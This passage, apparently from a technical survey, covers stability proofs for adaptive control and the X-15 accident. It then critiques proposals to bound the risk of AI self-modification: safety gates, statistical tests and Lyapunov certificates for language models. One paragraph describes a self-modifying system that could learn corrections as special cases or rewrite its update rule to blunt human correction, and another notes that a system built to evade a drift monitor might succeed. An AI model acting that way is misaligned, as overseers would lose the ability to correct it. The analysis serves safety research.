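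Sanei and French compared dead zones and projection by the worst-case size of the error, the control and the control's rate of change. Dead zones do better when the designer's limit on *a* is very cautious, while projection does better when the limit on the disturbance is very cautious. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that, for linear plants whose states are all measured, a form of projection can also protect against unmodelled dynamics wherever the plant starts.

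Leakage needs neither limit. It subtracts a multiple of θ from the update, so θ changes at the rate γ(x² − σθ) and falls back towards zero when the error is small. The drawback is that θ decays even when the controller still needs it. If a is 3, k is 1 and σ is 0.01, θ must be at least 2 to hold the machine steady, but at x = 0 it would decay. The system instead settles at θ = 2 and x = 0.14, where the error is just large enough to replace what leaks. Without leakage, and with no disturbance, x would have gone to zero.

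### When do the parameters converge?

The other way to prevent drift is to give the controller enough information to find the correct parameters. Let φ be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. These signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, over every window of length T,

∫ φφᵀ dt ≥ αI

where I is the identity matrix. The condition means that every window of data carries some minimum amount of information about every combination of parameters.

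For a single parameter, suppose the estimation error p shrinks at the rate φ²p. If φ fades like e⁻ᵗ, the total of φ² over all time is only ½, and p levels off at about 61 per cent of its starting value. If φ is sin t instead, φ² averages ½, and p falls below 0.01 per cent of its starting value within 20 seconds. In the adaptive example above, φ is x itself, so the controller removes the signal it needs to learn a as it brings x to zero. The earlier speed model with two identical sensors fails the condition for a different reason, which is that its two inputs are always equal, so no amount of data determines the difference between θ₁ and θ₂.

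With persistent excitation, the standard update rules tolerate small disturbances without the remedies. But the operator has to keep moving the machine, perhaps even when it should hold still, and has to avoid the frequencies at which the neglected dynamics respond. Annaswamy and Fradkov relate this to Alexander Feldbaum's "dual control" of 1960, in which a good controller both probes the system to learn about it and acts cautiously to keep it stable.

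Concurrent learning reuses recorded measurements alongside new ones. This reduces the need for probing, since a period of informative movement can be enough. *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (2026) combines concurrent learning with neural networks that model continuous-time dynamics.

### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, the experimental rocket plane X-15-3 broke up during its descent from about 266,000 feet and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies this as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Writers on adaptive control often cite the accident as a warning against adapting without a stability proof.

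The X-15's adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, had no Lyapunov function to prove it stable. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. It flew 65 times and gave a nearly constant response in very different flight conditions. But the gain sometimes exceeded the critical value for stability in flight, and the aircraft's motions then diverged.

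Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in an experiment that nobody had tested for such an environment began to arc, which disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported malfunction lights and the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft drifted to the right, and he switched to manual control of its small rockets. His inputs suggest he was misreading an instrument with two display modes. Ground controllers kept telling him he was in good shape, and then the aircraft entered a spin.

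The X-15 came out of the spin 29 seconds later, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance triggered the accident and that loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They list the design of the adaptive gain control as a contributing factor, and think the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also emphasise the combination of electrical, instrument and control failures. On this evidence, adaptation did not start the loss of control, but the adaptive control system contributed to the break-up.

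Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the controller a larger role in the crash. They had no flight-recorder data, so they represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. Their simulated aircraft drifted in heading, spun and oscillated, much like the real one, but it did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern controller that had a stability proof, the simulated aircraft completed its flight.

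Their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller goes further than the simulation supports. The proof covers damaged and saturated control surfaces, but not a pilot who misreads an instrument and steers the wrong way. If the later reconstruction is right, a better controller might have prevented the final oscillation but not the spin. NASA did not give up on adaptive control. According to its article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller chosen for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15.

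### Deep networks that learn in flight

The scalar example has one unknown number. If a whole function in the dynamics is unknown, a neural network can take the place of θx. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Akbari, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The transformer needs no training beforehand and updates the weights in all its layers during flight.

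Their V is the matrix version of the one above, half the squared tracking error plus a weighted squared error in the parameters. The update multiplies the tracking error by the sensitivity of the network's output to each weight, and adds leakage and projection. Because a transformer's output is not linear in its weights, the terms no longer cancel exactly. The remainder can grow with the square of the parameter error, so the proof applies only to a limited set of starting conditions and needs sufficiently large control gains. The proof also assumes that the designer knows exactly how the control acts on the machine, and it leaves out actuator lag, the kind of omission that Rohrs and colleagues exploited.

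Akbari and colleagues tested the controller on a Freefly Astro quadrotor flying a figure of eight. The root-mean-square tracking error was 0.2175 metres over 240 seconds. This shows that a transformer can learn fast enough to fly a real aircraft, but the theorem guarantees much less accuracy. Its formulas imply that the error bound that holds with 95 per cent probability is at least 6.3 times the largest permitted length of the weight vector. For example, a vector of 10,000 weights of typical size 0.1 has a length of 10, so the bound would be at least 63 metres if the state is a position in metres.

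According to the theorem, the error also stays within its bound from then on, with the stated probability. This cannot be true if the noise never fades, because such noise eventually pushes the error past any fixed bound, as in the first section. The inequalities do support a bound for a limited period.

Related work changes the update rule or the machine being controlled. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random exploration, a modern form of Feldbaum's probing, to the weight updates. A "temperature" that falls as learning progresses controls the exploration, and the paper derives a bound in probability on the tracking and parameter errors. *A Sliced Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification* (2025) uses projection to keep the weights of a quadrotor's attitude controller inside a fixed ball. *Neural Network-Based Adaptive Event-Triggered Control for Dual-Arm Unmanned Aerial Manipulator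 Systems* (2026) derives weight updates from a Lyapunov function for a two-armed flying robot.

A model can also adapt without changing its weights. In *LILAD*, Jena, Li and Xie (2025) give a transformer a short record of a new system's motion as a prompt, and it predicts how that system will move next. A second network supplies V, and the program shrinks any prediction that would not reduce V enough, so the predicted motion is always stable. Jena and colleagues assume the real system is stable too. If it were not, the model would still predict that it settles down.

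### What regulators accept

Aircraft engineers traditionally certify a linear controller by its margins, which measure how much extra gain or delay it can tolerate before becoming unstable. In *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, Dydek (2007) wrote that the lack of such margins for adaptive controllers was the main practical obstacle to using them in aerospace. The usual tools for calculating margins work once the controller's parameters have settled, but not while they are changing, which tends to happen during demanding manoeuvres. Dydek proposed calculating margins for adaptive controllers numerically.

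In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some changes after approval through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, the manufacturer should describe the planned modifications, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates. The manufacturer must test updates against criteria set in advance but does not have to provide a Lyapunov function, so the plan limits which updates are allowed without proving that every allowed update is safe.

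European aviation guidance is narrower. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 concept paper covers machine-learning models that developers train and freeze before approval, and excludes learning during operation. A controller like LyAT, whose weights change throughout the flight, therefore falls outside that guidance even if its stability proof is sound.

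## Can the total risk of many self-modifications be bounded?

A manufacturer with an authorised change plan may update a device many times, testing each update separately. An AI system that rewrites its own code or weights could make far more changes, and small risks would accumulate. If each change independently carries a 0.1 per cent risk of a fatal error, the chance of avoiding one is 37 per cent over 1,000 changes and below 1 in 20,000 over 10,000 changes. If the changes continue indefinitely, any constant independent risk makes a fatal error certain eventually.

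Suppose instead that the risk of the k-th change is at most δ/(k(k + 1)). This bound equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so the bounds for the first K changes add up to δ − δ/(K + 1), which is always below δ. The probability that any change ever fails is at most the sum of the separate risks, even if they are not independent. With δ = 0.01, the system therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving an unlimited number of changes. Shrinking risks alone do not guarantee this, since independent risks of 0.01/k go to zero but have an infinite sum, so the system eventually fails with probability 1.

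### Proofs or supermartingales?

Risk also stops accumulating if every change depends on the same assumption. In the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a self-modifying AI should have no significant independent risk at each change. He suggested something like mathematical proof, where the system proves that its next version is sound before switching to it. If the axioms are true, all the proofs hold. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the axioms are false, the risk from this source is still 1 per cent after a billion changes.

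In the comments, Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2011 work on the balanced pendulum, proposed a supermartingale instead. Each step can then carry some risk, as long as a possible move towards failure is offset by a possible move away from it.

Benja Fallenstein illustrated the idea with a civilisation that controls a share X of the universe's resources and can never recover if X reaches zero. If X does not fall on average, its expected value at any later time is at least its starting value. Since X is never above 1, the probability that X is still positive is at least that expected value. A civilisation that starts with 99 per cent of the resources therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of never losing everything. Fallenstein called X a supermartingale, but Steinhardt pointed out that a quantity that does not fall on average is a submartingale. The supermartingale is 1 − X, and applying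 Ville's inequality to it gives the same bound.

Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the goal. Ville's inequality makes the objection exact. If V is at least 1 at failure, then V is never smaller than the probability of eventual failure, so V can start at 0.01 only if the total risk is already at most 1 per cent. If every modification carries the same nonzero, independent risk, eventual failure is certain and V cannot start below 1.

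Steinhardt replied that restating a problem can help by suggesting ways to solve it. For example, a system could take a risk only if it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by as much. Suppose V is 0.01 and the next change has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. Failure would raise V to 1, so success has to lower it to about 0.009. V then works as a risk budget checked one change at a time.

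Yudkowsky asked where the guarantee for each step would come from. He argued that statistical testing could supply it only if the data were independent and identically distributed, because otherwise every change of context would break the guarantee. One reply noted that not all statistical tests need such data. Test supermartingales, for instance, do not, but they still need an assumption that connects past observations to future conditions. Steinhardt had suggested using subjective probabilities that one has reason to think are well calibrated, which leaves open how to establish calibration for a system that keeps changing.

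Löb's theorem limits the use of logical proofs, because a formal system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. An agent therefore can't approve a successor simply because the successor will rely on proofs from the same axioms. In his LessWrong post *Tiling Agents*, Yudkowsky calls this the Löbian obstacle. He offers partial ways around it but leaves the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, and he acknowledges that first-order logic is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip.

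Current coding agents that edit their own code use neither approach. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent systems favour changes that score higher on software engineering benchmarks.

### Why a classifier accepts ever fewer changes

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the n-th proposal if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that total risk is limited, and the sum of the tₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

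A classifier decides from some features x of the proposal, and safe and unsafe proposals can have the same features. Let R(x) be the probability of x among safe proposals divided by its probability among unsafe ones. Then t is the average, over unsafe proposals, of a quantity that equals R when the gate accepts and zero when it rejects. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

t ≤ √(E[R²]) × √δ

where E averages over unsafe proposals. Hölder's inequality generalises this to

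t ≤ Cδ^β, with β = 1 − 1/α and C = (E[R^α])^(1/α)

for any α above 1 for which the average is finite. Suppose the gate's risk falls as δₙ = 1/n². With α = 4, β is 0.75, so tₙ is at most C/n^1.5. These terms have a finite sum, which means the gate accepts only a finite number of safe changes on average, however long it runs.

In a numerical example, Scrivens assumes that a single feature follows a bell curve for both safe and unsafe proposals, with the safe mean one standard deviation higher. The δ's sum to 1 over a million proposals, and the best strategy makes them equal, so each δ is one in a million. The gate must then reject anything less than 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe mean. That threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the safe mean, and only 87 in a million safe proposals exceed it. A verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe has δ = 0 at every step, and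 Scrivens credits it with about 500,000 useful changes.

The proposed verifier accepts any model within the safe radius m/L of one already known to be safe, which takes a single distance calculation.

### Which assumptions produce the gap?

A total risk budget of 1 is generous, because with a million unsafe proposals there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one passes the gate. Cutting the budget to 0.01 lets the classifier accept only two useful changes, which strengthens Scrivens's case.

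But the gap depends heavily on the assumed overlap. If the means were five standard deviations apart, the classifier could accept almost 600,000 safe changes in a million, more than the verifier. In three simulated robot tasks, Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091, at which the classifier could accept fewer than two. Those measurements used features of the proposed controllers, and a gate with more data on their behaviour might separate safe controllers from unsafe ones better.

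The 500,000 is also an assumed figure, based on the verifier accepting half of all safe proposals. No theorem guarantees that rate, which depends on how large the proposals are compared with the safe radius.

Some risk schedules are also outside the scope of the impossibility theorem, which covers only risks that fall at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. The schedule 1/(n ln² n) falls more slowly but still has a finite sum. Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may then meet both conditions, and in the bell-curve example it does. The limit of 87 still applies to a million proposals with a total δ of 1, whatever the schedule. The difference is smaller for short deployments, with at most 9 useful changes in 100 proposals, compared with the 50 assumed for the verifier.

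One of the theorem's assumptions raises a deeper difficulty for the contrast between classification and verification. The theorem assumes that any region of feature space where safe proposals have positive probability also gives unsafe ones positive probability. The verifier's ball contains only safe models, so it violates this assumption if the features are the parameters themselves. A classifier could draw the same boundary, but no finite set of labelled examples can establish that the region inside contains no unsafe models.

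### What the experiments counted as safe

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested eighteen classifiers on a 240-parameter controller that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. A controller was unsafe if the robot's centre entered an obstacle on the test routes. None of the classifiers met both conditions. One network fitted its training data perfectly but accepted about a quarter of unsafe proposals. Another gate, which was retrained during the test, rejected everything after step 42. Even a tiny constant error rate has an infinite sum, so any gate with such a rate fails by definition.

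The ball verifier accepted all 500 proposals in its main test, and all were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. These proposals were about 30 times smaller than the standard ones, of which roughly 19 per cent were safe. A standard proposal moves the parameters by about 0.155, which is 21 times the safe radius in that test, so the verifier would have rejected practically all standard proposals.

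In other simulated tasks, a controller counted as "safe" if it earned enough reward. For a two-legged runner, the threshold was the 70th percentile among random controllers. Such tests can show whether the geometry works, but they measure performance more than safety.

The same is true of the test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Scrivens trained a LoRA adapter with 147,456 parameters and called a modified model safe if its perplexity stayed below twice the value after training, which was 16.3. All 50 random modifications inside the ball met this criterion, as did 92 of the 100 outside it. The reported acceptance rate was 35 per cent.

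This result holds only if L is an upper bound, which Scrivens did not prove. Scrivens estimated L from random changes and multiplied it by five. The estimate of 0.168 implies a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the adapter's parameter vector. All eight unsafe models were more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the trained model. If any of them was within 97, the estimate of L was too low. Perplexity is also a poor measure of harmful answers, so even a proven L would guarantee only that the model still predicts text reasonably well.

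Scrivens's unconditional result applies to small controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, for which L is proved. At the largest size, the proved L is 6,533 and the measured value is 8.5, so the safe radius is about 770 times smaller than the measured value would give. For GPT-2, a formula gives a radius of 0.00018, enough for three or four gradient steps. Scrivens's derivation includes how much later layers amplify a change, but the published radii fit a version of the formula that leaves this out, so a proved radius could be even smaller.

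A fixed ball also limits how much the system can improve. Guided search within one ball raised the robot controller's performance by 3 per cent while using 95 per cent of the radius. To go further, Scrivens moves to a new model inside the ball, measures its safety margin, estimates L again and draws a new ball. With Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, 42 such moves covered 234 times the radius of a single ball without a detected violation. But a separate test with 50 prompts found 20 violations that a simpler check had missed.

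Each new estimate of L can be wrong, so risk again accumulates as estimates are added. If each of the 42 estimates had an independent 1 per cent chance of being too low, there would be a 34 per cent chance that at least one was. Proving L instead of estimating it would remove that risk. Otherwise, the estimates need their own risk budget.

### Spending an error budget

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, changes its own program only after proving that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test, which compares a candidate system with the current one on a chosen utility, such as average accuracy. Accepting a candidate that is no better counts as an error.

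The k-th test may accept a change that is not a real improvement with a probability of at most δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 0.05, that is 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.045 per cent for the tenth. Every test counts towards the total, including those that reject a candidate. These probabilities never add up to more than 5 per cent, so with a probability of at least 95 per cent every accepted change is a real improvement, however long the process continues. The tests may depend on one another, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it.

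One of their tests uses a test supermartingale as its running score. Let Xᵢ be the candidate's score minus the current system's score on the i-th example, with values between −1 and 1. The running score starts at 1, and each example multiplies it by 1 + λXᵢ, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the candidate is no better than the current system on average, given the past, then by Ville's inequality the chance that the running score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The running score must therefore reach 40 in the first test and 2,200 in the tenth. The tester can check the running score at any time and accept the candidate as soon as the running score reaches the required level.

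The number of examples required grows slowly as tests accumulate. To have a 90 per cent chance of accepting a real improvement of one percentage point, a fixed-sample formula from Wu and colleagues requires about 236,000 examples in the first test and 994,000 in the millionth. A statistical gate can therefore keep accepting good changes at a finite total risk by using more examples in later tests. Scrivens's ceiling doesn't account for this, because it assumes the overlap between safe and unsafe proposals stays the same.

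The gate eventually stops accepting changes if there is a fixed limit on the evidence each test can provide. If no test result can be more than M times as likely for a real improvement as for a candidate that is no better, the chance of accepting an improvement in the k-th test is at most M times that test's error allowance. The expected number of acceptances over all time is then at most Mδ, where δ is the total error allowance across all tests. With M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 50. In one simulation with at most 512 observations per test, the chance of accepting a gain of 0.1 was 29 per cent at an error level of 5 per cent, but 4.6 per cent at the level allowed for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would have had only a 14.6 per cent chance at that lower level.

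### Did the budget help in practice?

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a program that chooses how finely to divide an interval when computing integrals. They ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each. When a quick screening on eight examples decided which changes to accept, 76.5 per cent of the runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. With the error budget, no run did, and the final success rate was 77.7 per cent rather than 75.8, but the budget required about nine times as many comparisons. Testing every change at a constant 5 per cent level also produced no errors and used slightly fewer comparisons than the budget.

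In synthetic experiments with noisier effects, the budget cut the share of runs with an error from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. Almost all the errors it prevented were accepting changes that had no effect. The stricter tests rejected some real improvements, so the final utility was lower. The case for a budget is therefore its guarantee over long sequences, which 40 rounds are too few to test.

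They also trained an image classifier through two rounds of changes. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate on 25,000 random draws, and the program adopted it. The second was 0.016 points less accurate than the adopted model on a new set of draws, and the program rejected it. This shows that the procedure can run on a real learning system, but two rounds are far too few to measure its long-run error rate.

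Wu and colleagues state that their theorem does not limit rare catastrophic losses, which an average can hide. The guarantee also requires a fixed utility and a valid sampling model. If conditions change, someone has to justify the tests again, which was Yudkowsky's objection in 2013. The system may rewrite the parts under test, but not its own evaluator, confirmation data or budget records. Changes to those need a separate argument.

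Requiring strict improvement prevents one kind of gradual decline. Wu and colleagues cite 2021 work on medical software by Feng, Emerson and Simon that describes this decline as "bio-creep". If regulators accept each update as long as it is no more than one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points. The 2021 work also studied limits on the total number of bad approvals.

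The theorem counts every wrong acceptance, even if someone later reverses it. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026) recommends keeping updates easy for people to undo, which could limit the damage from a mistake. But Wu and colleagues note that restoring an old checkpoint does not recover resources already spent. Restoring it also helps only if someone notices the mistake.

### Limits on capacity

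Passing a test on finite data becomes less informative as a system gains the ability to fit any data it sees. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, measure this ability by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. In their example, a model answers yes when a polynomial of degree d is positive, and may raise d whenever that improves its results. Such polynomials can produce any pattern of answers on d + 1 points. With 100 training examples, degree 99 fits even random labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence of accuracy on new inputs.

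Wang and colleagues prove that the standard learning guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if the set of all models the system could reach has a bounded VC dimension. The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the learner comes close to the best model available, whatever distribution the data come from. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. A class containing one model has a VC dimension of zero, but if each modification can switch to a different one-model class, the reachable models together could fit anything.

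The "Two-Gate" rule accepts a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the system within a fixed family of models whose capacity suits the amount of data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error. The proof assumes independent examples from an unchanging distribution, so, like the other statistical guarantees, it does not cover changes of context. Because the theorem concerns the worst case over all distributions, a system that exceeds the capacity limit loses the guarantee but may still learn well from the data it is given in practice, as large neural networks often do.

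In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), Wang and colleagues apply the idea to human correction. If a system's capacity is large relative to the number of corrective examples its supervisors have, it could learn each correction as a special case and leave its general behaviour unchanged. It could also change its update rule so that corrections have less effect while its ordinary performance stays high. Wang and colleagues therefore propose testing, after each modification, whether a small batch of corrections still changes behaviour on related cases. Their evidence is a small synthetic study, and they do not claim to have validated the idea on deployed systems.

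## What do the Lyapunov certificates proposed for language models establish?

A pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity, but researchers have not agreed on what a language model's state is. It could be the weights, the text so far, or a score computed from the model's answers. Several recent proposals choose one of these and define a Lyapunov function V on it. Most assume that V decreases, or derive the decrease from an assumed equation. Each also needs an argument connecting V to the model's behaviour.

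### Several models that adapt together

Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, considers an institution that runs several models, each of which keeps updating itself. The weights Wᵏ of model k change at the rate

−αWᵏ + γ Σⱼ Aₖⱼ(Φ − Wʲ)

plus random noise. Here α is the strength of a pull towards zero, γ is the strength of the coupling between models, and Φ is a fixed target that they share. The numbers Aₖⱼ describe how strongly each other model j affects model k, and they add up to 1 for each k. V is half the sum of all the squared weights.

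Suppose there are two models with one weight each, no noise, and Φ = 0. The sum of the weights shrinks at the rate α + γ, and their difference shrinks at the rate α − γ. If γ is greater than α, the difference grows exponentially, even though each model would be stable alone. In general, the system is stable as long as γ is below α/|λmin(A)|, where λmin(A) is the most negative eigenvalue of the matrix A (−1 for two models).

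The table gives results for five models with α = 0.1. In the complete network, every model affects every other equally. In the ring, each model responds to two neighbours, and in the star, four models respond only to a central one.

| Network | λmin(A) | Exact threshold for γ | Threshold in simulation | Threshold that V certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.25 | 0.400 | 0.404 | 0.400 |
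| Ring | −0.809 | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| Star | −1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.080 |

For the star, V certifies stability only up to a bound below the exact threshold, because V can rise for a while even when the system is stable. This error is safe because it only leaves some stable systems uncertified.

The thresholds depend on the sign of the coupling. The minus sign before Wʲ means that the coupling pushes each model in the opposite direction to its neighbours' weights, although Nagaraj describes it as a pull towards Φ and those weights. If each model moved towards the average of its neighbours, at a rate of γ times its distance from that average, the system would be stable for every γ and there would be no threshold. Which kind of coupling better describes models that share training data or a reward signal is an empirical question.

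Nagaraj acknowledges that the equation has other limits. If W stood for a language model's actual weights, the equation would pull them towards zero, where the model would no longer work. The equation also omits the gradient of the task loss. Nagaraj therefore suggests reading W as a small adapter, a projection of the weights or a summary statistic, but does not test whether any of these follows the equation. The simulations use the same equation as the theorems, so they check the algebra but not whether real models behave this way.

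The link to behaviour is even weaker. Nagaraj asserts that a large V corresponds to a shift in the models' outputs, but offers no evidence. A small V doesn't rule out such a shift, as the one-parameter example in the first section showed. Nagaraj leaves functions that measure changes in outputs to future work.

The paper also argues that a joint V can reveal problems that separate checks miss. In a simulation, ten uncoupled models all received the same small hidden push, which raised V by about 66 per cent on average. The joint alarm, set at 1.5 times the normal level, went off, but the individual alarms, set at twice the normal level, did not. If the individual alarms had also been set at 1.5 times the normal level, nine of the ten would have gone off. Adding up the models does average out some noise, but the joint and individual results differed in this simulation because the joint threshold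 was stricter.

### A proof that cannot fail

Nagaraj shows that a firm's proof of stability would be vacuous if it used a zero-knowledge proof every day to show that the decrease inequality holds at its models' current weights. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that convinces a reviewer that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

Without coupling, the assumed equation gives V an expected rate of change of −2αV + β, where β comes from the noise. Suppose the firm has to prove that this rate is at most −αV + β. This bound exceeds the rate by αV, which is never negative, so the inequality holds for all possible weights. The margin grows with V, so it is largest for weights that have blown up. With α = 0.1, it is 0.1 when V is 1 and 100,000 when V is a million. The firm also calculates the rate from the assumed equation rather than from observed changes, so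 the proof would succeed even if the real weights followed a different rule.

Nagaraj instead proposes proving that γ is below the threshold that V certifies, and repeating the proof only when the configuration changes. The calculation needs only α, γ and A. A zero-knowledge proof can verify the arithmetic without revealing A, but it cannot verify that the declared numbers describe the real models.

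The paper's governance workflow still includes the vacuous proof. The firm is to sample the live weights (Nagaraj recommends daily), compute V and its expected rate of change, and submit a proof. A failed proof would alert the model risk committee, but the proof can never fail if the declared numbers are in the stable range. Nagaraj also suggests checking whether V itself stays within its expected long-run range, a test that a system could fail.

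### Adding a parameter change to a state

*Calibrated Transparency*, a 2025 proposal for governing frontier models, confuses two of the places where a certificate can apply. It defines V on a system state x, with a safe set of states, but then uses V to approve changes to the parameters. A training update Δθ is acceptable if

V(x + Δθ) ≤ V(x) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. If the test fails, the program tries a smaller step. According to the proposal, updates therefore "provably stay within the safe set".

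The sum x + Δθ has no clear meaning, because x describes the system's state and θ describes the model. Suppose x is a machine's distance from its target, V is x², and the controller moves the machine from x to x − θx at each step. With θ = 0.5, the distance halves each time. At x = 1, an update of Δθ = −0.6 passes the test, since V(1 − 0.6) is only 0.16. But the update changes θ to −0.1, so the distance then grows by 10 per cent at every step.

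One fix is to treat x as the model's parameters. The safe set is then a set of models, and someone has to prove that every model in it behaves safely, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do for small networks. Another fix is to compute the next state under the updated controller and compare the value of V there with its value at the current state. The inequality between the two values would have to hold at every state in the region, not only the current one.

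The tolerance ε also lets small increases in V add up, as the allowance β does in the finite-time bound. If V starts at 0.5, the limit is 1 and ε is 0.001, then 500 acceptable updates can take V to the limit. The procedure stops updating once V exceeds the limit. If x stands for the parameters, V can then exceed the limit by at most ε, but this guarantee comes from the stopping rule, not from a decrease in V. If x is the state of a machine, the machine keeps moving after the updates stop, so V can keep rising.

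Two other formulas in the proposal fail simple checks. Its stability index is e^(−|r|), where r is the rate of change of V, and must be at least 0.9. A V that rises at the rate 0.1 therefore passes, while one that falls at the rate 1 fails. The proposal's main theorem bounds the total risk by adding up the probabilities εᵢ of the separate failures and subtracting max(0, εᵢ + εⱼ − 1 + ρᵢⱼ) for each pair, where ρᵢⱼ is an upper bound on their dependence. If ρᵢⱼ is set to 1, which is always a valid upper bound, the formula gives two failures with probabilities of 10 per cent each a total risk of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, although the true risk is at least 10 per cent.

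The proposal does not contain a Lyapunov function V for any language model. Its roadmap leaves constructing Lyapunov certificates to months 7 to 18, and its author asks readers whether the approach is feasible for models with billions of parameters.

### Drift in a model's answers

The Goal Drift Index in *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's answers instead of its weights, which brings it closer to behaviour. It compares the current answer with the model's first answer. The index combines changes in meaning (weighted 0.38), the distribution of recent answers (0.29), layout (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The improvement process stops if the total exceeds 0.44, a threshold set using 18 calibration tasks.

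They tested this on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. In each cycle the program gave the model a new prompt based on an assessment of its last answer, so the "self-improvement" did not change the model's weights. Scores rose by 18 per cent on coding, 17 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on truthfulness, while the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. They did not run a comparison without the safeguards, so it is unclear whether the safeguards kept the drift low. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 per cent and 91.5 per cent.

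The index rose over the cycles on average, and on 68 of the 189 tasks individually, so it is not a Lyapunov function. The argument in an appendix that drift should level off depends on the assumption that each cycle multiplies the existing drift by a factor L below 1 and then adds a constant. Elsewhere, L is instead defined as the most that drift can change per unit change in quality. Under that definition, L = 0.5 would still allow drift to rise by 0.05 every time quality moved up or down by 0.1.

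An answer can have a low index and still be bad. Even if the numerical representation of its meaning pointed in exactly the opposite direction from the original, this would add only 0.38 to the index, too little to reach the threshold by itself. Correcting a wrong answer also counts as drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot detect a problem present from the start, and that a system designed to evade it might succeed.

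Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, also score behaviour directly. Their drift score D is 0.6 times the weighted share of rules an agent breaks, plus 0.4 times a measure of how much its recent actions differ from those in a compliant session. They assume that D changes at the rate α − γD plus noise, where α is now the natural rate of drift and γ the rate of recovery. The average of D then settles at α/γ, and their design criterion requires γ to exceed α, which keeps this average below 1. But D cannot exceed 1 by definition, so the criterion rules out very little. An agent with α/γ = 0.9 would meet it while breaking at least 83 per cent of its rules on average.

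An earlier version of the same paper multiplied the reliabilities of separate agents, which requires their failures to be independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption in 18,000 trials with pairs of agents. When the two agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90 per cent of the cases where either did. If each copy fails 39 per cent of the time, both would fail in 15 per cent of cases if their failures were independent, but the measured overlap implies about 37 per cent. A second copy is therefore a much weaker safeguard than the multiplication suggests.

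### Decrease conditions that nobody has proved

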